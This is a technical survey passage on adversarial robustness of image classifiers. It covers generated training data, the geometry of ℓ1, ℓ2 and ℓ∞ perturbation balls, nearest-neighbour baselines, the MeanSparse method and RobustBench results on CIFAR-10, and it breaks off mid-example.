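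Even crude generated images improve robustness a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million blurry samples. Mixing these with the real images raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about as much as weight averaging. Images from their diffusion model raised it by 6.29 points. Even when the classifier that labelled the generated images was only 74.47% accurate, the network reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with about 54.4% without generated images.

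Networks with certificates also overfit, so a weak test attack can't be the explanation. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt, its clean accuracy continued to rise but its certified ℓ2 accuracy fell. They attributed this to robust overfitting on a small dataset and used generated images to counter it. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that training with one, five or ten million such images nearly eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy in four architectures. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 69.05% at ℓ2 radius 36/255, and the networks that had the largest gaps gained the most.

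More training images bring diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also describe an ℓ∞ adversarially trained network that reached 74% robust accuracy with 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted to that work levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that part of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because some of the perturbed images also fool people.

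Recent work therefore uses the diffusion model for more than generating extra images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations. This improved ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including in CIFAR-10 runs that already used up to 50 million generated images.

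## Why do the balls around training points not cover new points?

If a network correctly classifies every image within ℓ2 distance ε of a training image x, and a new image z of the same class lies at distance r < ε from x, then robustness around z is guaranteed only up to distance ε − r. By the triangle inequality, moving z by a distance s leaves it at most r + s from x, so it stays inside the ball if s ≤ ε − r. If r ≥ ε, the ball guarantees no robustness around z.

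This bound is the best possible without knowing more about the network, because the network may make an error just outside the ball, on the side where z lies, at a distance barely more than ε − r from z. At ε = 0.5, a single ball guarantees a robust radius of 0.5 only for an exact copy of the training image. Several overlapping balls might together guarantee that radius for a new point z, but at least one of their centres would have to lie within 0.5 of z.

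### How far new images are from the training set

CIFAR-10 images are much further apart than that. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, measured the mean squared difference between each held-out image and its nearest training image. The average was 0.1284 with pixel values from −1 to 1, or 0.0321 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Summed over all 3,072 coordinates, this is 98.6, which corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 9.9. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) reports 0.0291 for 1,000 other images, which gives a distance of 9.5 if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

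The distance from a typical new image to its nearest training image is therefore about twenty times the usual radius of 0.5. Yet MadryLab's network trained at that radius withstands attacks of size 0.5 on 70% of test images. The balls around the training images can explain almost none of this robustness. A few test images could be near-copies of training images, since the distance is only an average, but for the rest, the robustness has to come from how the network generalises.

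Balls large enough to cover new points would make some balls from different classes overlap. To guarantee a robust radius of 0.5 around an image 9.9 from its centre, a ball would need a radius of 10.4. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that the closest two images from different classes, among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images without duplicates, were 3.61 apart. Once the radius exceeds 1.8, the balls around those two images overlap, and no classifier can give both labels to an input in the overlap.

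### Covering a surface with balls

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute the problem to the shape of the data. They assume that the images of each class lie on a manifold, which is a k-dimensional surface, usually curved, inside the d-dimensional space of all possible images. For example, photographs of one object on a turntable form a closed curve, so k is 1 however many pixels the photographs have. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. For a curve in the space of CIFAR-10 images, it is 3,071.

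The attacker may start from any point on the manifold, so a robust classifier has to be correct throughout the tube of points within ε of the manifold. Let ρ be half the smallest distance between two classes, which is the largest radius at which any classifier could be robust everywhere on the manifold. Let δ be the greatest distance from any point on the manifold to the nearest training image of the same class.

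Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as an ideal procedure that produces a network that is correct within ρ of every training image but may behave arbitrarily elsewhere. By the argument above, this network is correct throughout the tube if δ is at most ρ − ε.

The paper compares adversarial training with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image. An attacked image is at most ε + δ from some training image of its own class and at least 2ρ − ε from every image of another class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore correct throughout the tube if δ is at most 2(ρ − ε), so its training images can be twice as far apart as those for adversarial training.

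On CIFAR-10, ρ is at most 1.8. At ε = 0.5, the guarantee for the balls requires δ to be at most 1.3, and the one for the nearest-neighbour classifier requires δ to be at most 2.6. Typical distances are near 9.9, so neither guarantee applies.

The number of images needed to close this gap depends on k, because dividing the spacing by c takes about c^k times as many images. If k were 20, reducing the spacing from 9.9 to 1.3 would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ times as many. The 50 million generated images of the previous section are a thousand times as many as the original 50,000, which at k = 20 would reduce the spacing only from 9.9 to about 7. They still helped to raise ℓ2 robust accuracy from 74.50% to 84.86%, so better coverage by balls cannot explain their contribution.

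### When the factor of two matters

The two conditions above are sufficient but not always necessary. To show that the difference between them can be real, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell take two flat, parallel k-dimensional surfaces a distance of 2 apart, so that ρ = 1. Suppose a point on one surface is r from the nearest training point, and the attacker pushes it a distance ε straight towards the other surface. The pushed point is then √(r² + ε²) from that training point, by Pythagoras.

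- The ball of radius 1 still contains it if r is at most √(1 − ε²), which is 0.87 at ε = 0.5.
- The nearest-neighbour classifier is sure to get it right if √(r² + ε²) is at most 2 − ε, so r can be as large as 2√(1 − ε), or 1.41.

The spacings differ by a factor of 1.63, so the numbers of training points differ by a factor of about 1.63^k, which is 2.7 for k = 2 and 18,000 for k = 20. For every value of ε, this factor is at least of order 2^(k/2).

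This theorem compares what the two methods guarantee. A point outside every ball counts against adversarial training because the idealised network could misclassify it, although a real network may well classify it correctly.

A second theorem shows that even if the balls cover the whole manifold, they fill only a tiny part of the tube when the codimension is high. For a flat two-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, with training points on the most widely spaced square grid whose balls still cover the surface, the theorem's upper bound simplifies to about π/d of the tube's volume. That is 26% in 12 dimensions, 0.6% in 502 and 0.1% in 3,072.

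The uncovered volume overstates the problem, because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its outer edge. If the surface is flat, a point on it at distance r = 0.3 from a training point with a ball of radius 0.5 is safe against perpendicular perturbations up to √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4. The ball still misses nearly all of the tube's volume near that point, because most of that volume is more than 0.4 from the surface.

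### Experiments on planes and circles

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the argument on two parallel squares, each with side length 20 and separated by a distance of 2, in spaces of increasing dimension. They placed 450 training points on grids and trained small networks with PGD at ℓ2 radius 1. The test points were at the centres of the grid cells, exactly 1 from the nearest training points, where robustness within the balls guarantees nothing. As the codimension rose, smaller perturbations fooled the network. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors at any radius they tried, but the layout suits it because identical grids on the two squares put its boundary exactly halfway between them.

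The decline was modest, however. In their follow-up paper, accuracy under attack, averaged over a range of radii, fell from 94% in codimension 10 to 87% in codimension 500, while the share of the tube inside the balls fell by a factor of about 40. The network had clearly learned much more than the labels inside the balls.

Denser training grids helped, especially in low codimension, but adversarial training with 6,498 points still performed worse than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. On the densest grid, every test point is within 0.25 of a training point. Since the training balls have radius 1, a network that was correct throughout them would withstand every perturbation up to 0.75. Any error closer than that is a failure of training inside the balls, not a result of gaps between them. The balls of the two classes touch, so only a boundary exactly halfway between the squares would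 classify all the balls correctly.

Another experiment used ordinary networks trained on two concentric circles. Nearly all one-step ℓ2 attacks on these networks pointed away from the circle rather than along it. The last column below gives the share we would expect from random directions.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular to the circle | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
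| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | about 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attacks clearly tend to push points off the manifold when the codimension is low. We can learn little about the attacks from the result in high codimension, because almost every direction there leads off the manifold.

### Cells in place of balls

The Voronoi cell of a training point is the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training point. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives every input in a cell the label of that cell's training point. Together the cells cover the whole input space, and around a densely sampled manifold they are long in the directions perpendicular to the manifold, where balls around the training points cover too little.

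In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) therefore let the attacker move anywhere in the training image's Voronoi cell. They ignore the borders between cells of the same class, so only images of other classes limit the attack. To save time, they check only the ten nearest images from each of the other classes, and they stop the attack when its next step would leave the cell. The method needs no radius, because cells are smaller where the classes are close together.

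The table gives accuracy averaged over a range of attack radii.

| Data | Norm | Ball | Voronoi cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel squares, codimension 10 | ℓ2 | 94% | 99% |
| Parallel squares, codimension 500 | ℓ2 | 87% | 92% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 67% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 29% | 29% |

On MNIST, much of the gain comes from radii above 0.3, the limit used to train the network in the "Ball" column. Training for longer with a ball of radius 0.4 raised the average to 76%. The attacks were also basic by current standards. On CIFAR-10, the Voronoi network had lower clean accuracy but was more robust at larger radii, and the two networks performed about equally overall.

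We should expect the CIFAR-10 result if the cells' labels are unreliable. The method assumes that an image has the same class as its nearest training image, which is often false on CIFAR-10, as the next comparison shows.

### Nearest neighbours against adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, ask whether adversarial training does better than the nearest-neighbour classifier at all. Their main theorem concerns a test image that is closer to its nearest training image of the correct class than to any training image of another class, by more than a gap g. A perturbation of length s can increase the distance to the correct class by at most s and reduce the distance to another class by at most s, so the nearest-neighbour prediction cannot change if s is below g/2. If the two distances are 9 and 12, for example, the image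 is robust up to 1.5.

If the classes are at least a distance D apart, the classifier is correct within D/2 of every training image. As the number of training images grows without limit, the same becomes true of test images, because each one eventually has a training image of its own class arbitrarily close to it. The result for test images requires dense sampling, which CIFAR-10 lacks.

Hagai and Weiss split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as dogs against frogs. They trained ResNet-18s with the TRADES variant of adversarial training, using ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. They tested these networks against ℓ2 perturbations of length up to √d × 8/255, or 1.74, which is the distance from the centre of the ℓ∞ cube to its corners.

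| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ℓ2 at 1.74 | ℓ2 at 1.74, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary training | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| TRADES on ℓ∞ attacks, tuned | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% | 29.3% |
| TRADES on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% | 29.6% |

Hagai and Weiss also tested all 69 CIFAR-10 networks then available from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard. The nearest-neighbour classifier beat almost all of them under the ℓ2 attack, including networks trained with millions of extra images. They conclude that adversarial training protects against the perturbations it trains on but fails against others that are "only slightly different".

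The ℓ2 perturbations differ substantially from the ℓ∞ ones. Their radius of 1.74 is about three and a half times the usual 0.5. The ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ cube and reaches 55 times as far along any single coordinate. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that robustness under one norm does not guarantee robustness under another. For two concentric spheres, the best boundary under ℓ∞ is so close to the inner sphere that an ℓ2 perturbation of order 1/√d can cross the boundary.

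The nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the problem has only two classes. With equal numbers of images in each, a classifier that always answers "dog" scores 50% at every radius, and the nearest-neighbour classifier beats this by three points under the ℓ2 attack. Its robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 75.1% at any radius, while MadryLab's ℓ2-trained network reaches 70% at radius 0.5 on ten classes.

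Hagai and Weiss report an even larger advantage on MNIST, 85.4% against less than 4% for the TRADES networks. But their ℓ2 radius is 8.4, large enough to turn many digit images completely black. No classifier can give the black image both labels, so the reported 99.4% for the nearest-neighbour classifier on training images is hard to explain.

The strongest part of the study is the last column of the CIFAR-10 table, where a network trained on both kinds of attack was robust at radius 1.74 on under 30% of its own training images. Gaps between the balls cannot explain these errors, because they occur inside the balls. At this radius, adversarial training already fails on most of the training images.

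Hagai and Weiss expect nearest neighbours to work better in other feature spaces than on raw pixels, which they do not recommend comparing for image classification. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, had already applied nearest neighbours to a network's internal activations. Fooling their CIFAR-10 model took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 2.30, although a better attack might need less. They also proved that if the network computing the features has Lipschitz constant K and the two feature distances differ by g, the classifier is robust within a radius of g/(2K). Distances between features may also be more informative than distances between pixels, since Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often on images far from the training data in feature space.

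### If the classes are well separated, what goes wrong?

The distances between images also support a more hopeful argument. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images where necessary.

| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Training separation ÷ radius |
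|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

In every dataset, the separation is more than twice the usual radius, so the ℓ∞ cubes around images of different classes do not overlap. The ℓ2 distance of 3.61 from Risse and colleagues suggests that the ℓ2 balls do not overlap either, since half of it is 1.8, well above the usual ℓ2 radius. The 3.61 may be too high, because they searched only 10,000 images. Their smallest ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.27, compared with 0.212 in Yang and colleagues' larger search. If the ℓ2 distance shrank in the same proportion, half of it would be about 1.4, still nearly three times the usual radius.

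Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier exists for such data. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. An unperturbed image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation shorter than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction stays correct.

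This classifier is also locally smooth, meaning that moving the input by s changes each score by at most s/r. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets. They attribute the shortfall to training methods that either fail to make the network smooth enough around the data or generalise poorly. Adversarial training, TRADES and a method that adds unlabelled images produced the smoothest and most robust networks in their experiments, but all three left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES and the unlabelled-image method.

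Later results with generated images support their view. Wang and colleagues improved both clean and ℓ2 robust accuracy without collecting new photographs, so the earlier networks had not reached a limit set by the data.

The existence proof is weaker support, because its classifier is defined using every possible image of every class. With only the training images, the same formula gives the nearest-neighbour classifier, which misclassifies a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images even with two classes. Separation ensures that a good boundary exists, but a learner still has to find it in the large space between the training images.

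We also can't infer the best training radius from the separation between classes. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) compared the two under the ℓ∞ norm, for random corruptions rather than attacks. The best training radius was about twice the separation radius on a two-dimensional dataset but less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

A robust boundary may also be harder for a network to represent. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for two concentric spheres, the number of linear regions a ReLU network needs to keep its boundary very close to the best one grows exponentially with the dimension. Deep networks can have exponentially many regions, so this does not rule out a robust network, but the network may need to be large.

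### Does a low error rate still put errors nearby?

Another argument needs neither gaps between balls nor directions off the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, study two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in n dimensions. They prove that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average ℓ2 distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

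Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

with Φ⁻¹ again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The bound comes from the shape of a high-dimensional sphere. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. Errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. With n = 500, a cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of about 0.10. Most points are therefore close to the cap. Doubling the cap's distance from the equator requires an error rate about 6,000 times lower.

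Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points to distinguish between two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and found no errors among 20 million random test points. They still found errors by using an attack restricted to the spheres, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Across 60 networks of three designs, the average distance was always close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate.

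This example also shows that a network can generalise well without coverage. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart, while the best possible robust radius is 0.15. The balls around training points therefore contain practically no new points, yet the network classifies almost all new points correctly. Its errors lie on the manifold itself, which has codimension 1, so high codimension cannot cause them.

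Even on the spheres, a network can avoid being vulnerable. One with squared activations, trained on an unlimited supply of points, learned a boundary with no errors. When trained on only a million points, the same architecture learned a boundary that was wrong in more than 300 of the 500 directions, although its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. These deviations largely cancel out for a random point, but an attacker can exploit them one at a time.

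The bound depends on the data being spread evenly in every direction, and natural images are not. Gilmer and colleagues show this with MNIST, whose images vary far more in some directions than in others. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors at one end of the direction of greatest variation. This set contained 1% of the images, and the average ℓ2 distance to it was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3, so its error rate alone does not explain why they are so close.

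*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) makes the even less realistic assumption that all possible arrays of pixel values are equally likely. It shows that, under this assumption, most large images in a class are much closer to the edge of the class than two images typically are to each other. Almost all such arrays look like random noise, so the result does not limit robustness on photographs.

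Adversarial training provides evidence that the sphere bound does not carry over to CIFAR-10. When MadryLab trained at ℓ2 radius 0.5, the clean error rate roughly doubled. Doubling the error rate on the spheres would force the nearest errors closer to most points, but on CIFAR-10 they moved further away, and robust accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from almost zero to 70%.

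## How robust are the best ℓ2-trained models, and against which other attacks?

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 0.5, the most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 87.28% and a clean accuracy of 95.51%. Bunzel reports a mean robust accuracy of 76.36% and a mean clean accuracy of 91.79% across all 20 networks on the leaderboard.

The record has risen about 17 points since 2019, when MadryLab's ResNet-50 reached about 70%. By 2023, larger networks and generated training images had raised it to 84.97%, with Wang and colleagues' WideResNet (84.86% in their own test). MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, added the last 2.3 points in 2024. The newest RobustBench network in Bunzel's comparison is also from 2024, so later work may have passed the record without appearing there.

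### How MeanSparse works

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a network that has already been through adversarial training and leave its weights unchanged. For the ℓ2 record they used Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16. Each layer of such a network computes many channels, and each channel measures one learned feature across the image. MeanSparse adds a filter to every channel, just before the activation function:

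1. Run the training images through the network once, recording the channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Replace any value within ασ of the mean by μ itself.
3. Pass all other values on unchanged.

For example, if a channel has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.5, and α is 0.2, every value between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes 0.4, while a value of 0.55 does not change. If the channel's values follow a normal distribution, the filter replaces about 16% of them. All channels share one α, which Amini and colleagues choose by trying several values and keeping one that improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy much. The pass over the CIFAR-10 training images took 95 seconds for a WideResNet.

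The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about an image's class, but an attacker can still combine many of them. The filter lowered the ℓ2 record network's clean accuracy by only 0.05 points, which supports the claim that these variations carry little information. The filter does not replace adversarial training, because an ordinarily trained network with the filter still lost nearly all its accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 4/255.

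### Is the record real?

The filter's output is constant near the mean, so its gradient there is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no information about how to move a value out of the blocked range, even when a slightly larger change would succeed. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masking can explain the improvement under attacks that use gradients. To check whether masking explains the whole improvement, they ran several attacks on a ResNet-18 trained with ℓ∞ perturbations. All but one of the attacks below use ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

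| Attack | Original network | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 84.59% | 84.32% | 83.51% |
| APGD with two losses | 49.12% | 50.37% | 51.36% |
| 50-step PGD | 51.56% | 53.89% | 55.50% |
| PGD adapted to MeanSparse | 51.56% | 53.56% | 55.26% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 57.37% | 60.30% | 61.52% |
| APGD, ℓ2 radius 128/255 | 59.98% | 61.36% | 61.74% |

The adapted attack penalises changes to features that the filter would block, which steers the perturbation towards other features. Accuracy under this attack is only about 0.3 points lower than under plain PGD, and Amini and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvement is real. But the adapted attack is weaker than APGD, which does not take the filter into account. At α = 0.20, the network's accuracy is 50.37% under APGD and 53.56% under the adapted attack.

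The improvement from MeanSparse also shrinks as the ℓ∞ attack gets stronger. At α = 0.20 it is 2.9 points under Square Attack, 2.3 under PGD and 1.25 under APGD. A better attack might reduce it further. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so the improvement under it is evidence against pure gradient masking. But Square Attack searches for small improvements in the loss, and MeanSparse's filter can hide those too.

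A more direct test would compute gradients as if the filters were absent, or find perturbations on the original network and try them on the filtered one. It would also target the ℓ2 record network, whereas the adapted attack targeted only the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18. RobustBench invites such attacks from outside researchers because new defences could become tuned to AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also did not include the record network among the 30 models they tested with their larger collection of attacks. The unfiltered network's 84.97% is therefore the safer figure for what ℓ2 adversarial training has achieved.

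### What does the robustness cost in clean accuracy?

Bunzel compares each robust network with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar architecture. The ℓ2 networks lose the least clean accuracy.

| Leaderboard | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Lost, exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 at 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
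| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The ℓ2 average depends on rough matches, because only nine of the 20 networks have a published, ordinarily trained counterpart with exactly the same architecture. The record network is 0.17 points more accurate than its counterpart, a smaller WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy, but a WideResNet-28-10 in the same comparison reaches 96.0%. The record network also trained on millions of generated images, which improve clean accuracy by themselves. It is still four points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which reaches 99.50%.

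Bunzel attributes the small loss in clean accuracy to ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5 being a weaker threat than ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Wang and colleagues' results favour this explanation over the possibility that training methods are better for ℓ2. They trained the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture for both norms, and clean accuracy was 95.54% for ℓ2 and 93.26% for ℓ∞.

The loss of clean accuracy also rises steeply with the ℓ2 radius. MadryLab's ResNet-50s lost 2.5 points when trained at 0.25, 4.4 at 0.5 and 13.6 at 1. In *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) choose ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii of similar strength by giving the ℓ2 ball and the ℓ∞ cube the same volume. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 then corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of about 0.84. Interpolating between MadryLab's networks puts the loss at that radius near 11 points, which is more than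 the ℓ∞ average. This estimate is crude, since MadryLab did not tune its training and volume is only one way to compare two threats, but it gives no reason to expect a small loss of accuracy at larger ℓ2 radii.

### How much robustness transfers between norms?

Araujo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on one norm and attacked them with PGD in the other, at roughly equal-volume radii.

| Training | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD at 0.8 | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD at 0.03 |
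|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 52% | 37% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 37% | 43% |

In the table, training on the same norm as the attack improves robustness by 15 points against ℓ2 attacks and 6 against ℓ∞ attacks, but training on the other norm still provides most of the robustness. This supports a milder claim than their conclusion that ℓ2 defences are inadequate against ℓ∞ attacks, and vice versa. All of these figures might be lower under AutoAttack.

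Robustness transfers much less well to the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates and has a usual radius of 12 on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, tested a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. Its accuracy was 48.1% against those attacks and 59.8% against ℓ2 attacks at 0.5, but only 7.7% against ℓ1 attacks. Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on ℓ2 attacks, reached 71.6% under ℓ2 PGD at about the same ℓ2 radius.

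Croce and Hein report that networks trained on ℓ2 attacks are partly robust to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, while ℓ1 training gives little protection against ℓ∞ attacks, and vice versa. Training on ℓ1 attacks also gives good robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

### What the shapes of the balls explain

Suppose an attacker changes k coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount. The table shows the largest change per coordinate that each norm allows. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no change can exceed 1.

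| Coordinates changed | ℓ1 at 12 | ℓ2 at 0.5 | ℓ∞ at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 400 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 3,072 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.031 |

The ℓ1 attacker can replace 12 colour values completely. A network that is robust only inside the ℓ∞ cube is guaranteed to withstand changes to those values about 1/32 as large, and a network robust inside the ℓ2 ball is guaranteed to withstand changes 1/7 as large. Against ℓ∞ attacks, which change every coordinate, the ℓ2 guarantee falls short by a factor of 3.5. This fits the intermediate position of ℓ2-trained networks.

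Araujo and colleagues explain the limited transfer by comparing volumes. They prove that if a ball and a cube have equal volumes, the share of the cube inside the ball approaches zero as the number of coordinates grows. For CIFAR-10, a random point in the cube of half-width 8/255 is almost always about 1.0 from the centre, outside the equal-volume ball of radius 0.84. At the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the overlap is a larger share of the ball than of the cube, with roughly a fifth of the ball inside the cube.

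Volume does not predict accuracy, though. In the experiments of Araujo and colleagues, none of the ℓ2 PGD perturbations lay inside the ℓ∞ cube, yet the ℓ∞-trained network still withstood the attack on 37% of images, so its robustness must extend beyond the cube it trained on. At the same ℓ2 length, the largest coordinate of the perturbations averaged 0.075 on the ordinary network and 0.2 on the ℓ∞-trained one, because the ℓ2 attack makes larger changes to fewer pixels once small changes to many pixels stop working.

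### Robustness to two norms can imply a third

A network that withstands both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks may not need separate training for ℓ2. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculate the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ cube. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, its radius is only about 0.22, but the guaranteed radius is much larger for a linear classifier.

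Let the classifier have weights w and signed score s. The ℓ1 attacker does best by changing only the coordinate with the largest weight, which lowers the score by 12 max|wᵢ|. (This ignores the limits on pixel values.) The ℓ∞ attacker changes every coordinate and lowers it by (8/255) Σ|wᵢ|. If the classifier withstands both, each of these amounts is below s. The squared length of w is at most its largest absolute entry times the sum of all of them, so

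‖w‖₂² ≤ max|wᵢ| × Σ|wᵢ| < s² / (12 × 8/255).

The ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, s/‖w‖₂, is therefore more than √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61, which is larger than the standard radius of 0.5. The exact formula in the 2019 paper gives the same value to two decimal places.

Deep networks are linear only in small regions, so for them this is a rule of thumb. In 2021, Croce and Hein based a training method on it called extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), which uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Three epochs of E-AT on their ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 still raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 59.8% to 68.1%. Accuracy under ℓ1 attacks rose from 7.7% to 48.7%, while accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 48.1% to 44.3%.

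The method should fail when the ℓ2 radius is well above 0.61, and *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) provides a test. With the ℓ2 radius raised to 1.5 and the other two radii unchanged, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with E-AT had 25.5% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 35.7% when trained on the worst of the attacks. The threshold isn't sharp, however. With the ℓ∞ radius reduced to 2/255, the formula guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.31, but E-AT still did as well as training on the worst attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

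### Natural corruptions and unfamiliar attacks

Jiang and Singh also tested CIFAR-10 networks, all WideResNet-28-10s, on common image corruptions and on six attacks absent from training. The corruption results are averages over five levels of severity. The attacks include adversarial fog and snow, elastic distortion, and changes to a small number of pixels. The last column counts only the images that a network classifies correctly under all six attacks.

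| Training | Common corruptions | Average over six attacks | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 adversarial | 78.2% | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 77.2% | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 73.4% | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| Worst of three norms | 71.0% | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| RAMP | 75.5% | 50.9% | 26.1% |
| Method designed for corruptions | 91.1% | 42.7% | 0.0% |

The ℓ2-trained network does 3.8 points better on corruptions than the ℓ∞-trained one. Part of this gap may reflect higher clean accuracy, which ℓ2-trained networks usually have. The specialised method does far better than either, so ℓ2 adversarial training is a poor choice if natural corruptions are the main concern. The advantage of ℓ2 over ℓ∞ training also depends on the attack. When the attacker changed a few pixels, the ℓ2-trained network had 67.5% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained network had 55.5%, but under adversarial snow the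 ℓ2-trained network had only 26.1%, against 32.9% for the ℓ∞-trained one.

### When robustness to different norms conflicts

Jiang and Singh credit Tramèr and Boneh (2019) with finding that gaining robustness to one kind of perturbation can reduce robustness to another. A simple example shows why no training method can always avoid this.

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and the classifier has two kinds of feature. One strong feature always equals y. Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.05y plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.05y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y almost every time.

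- An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but can hardly move the average of the weak ones.
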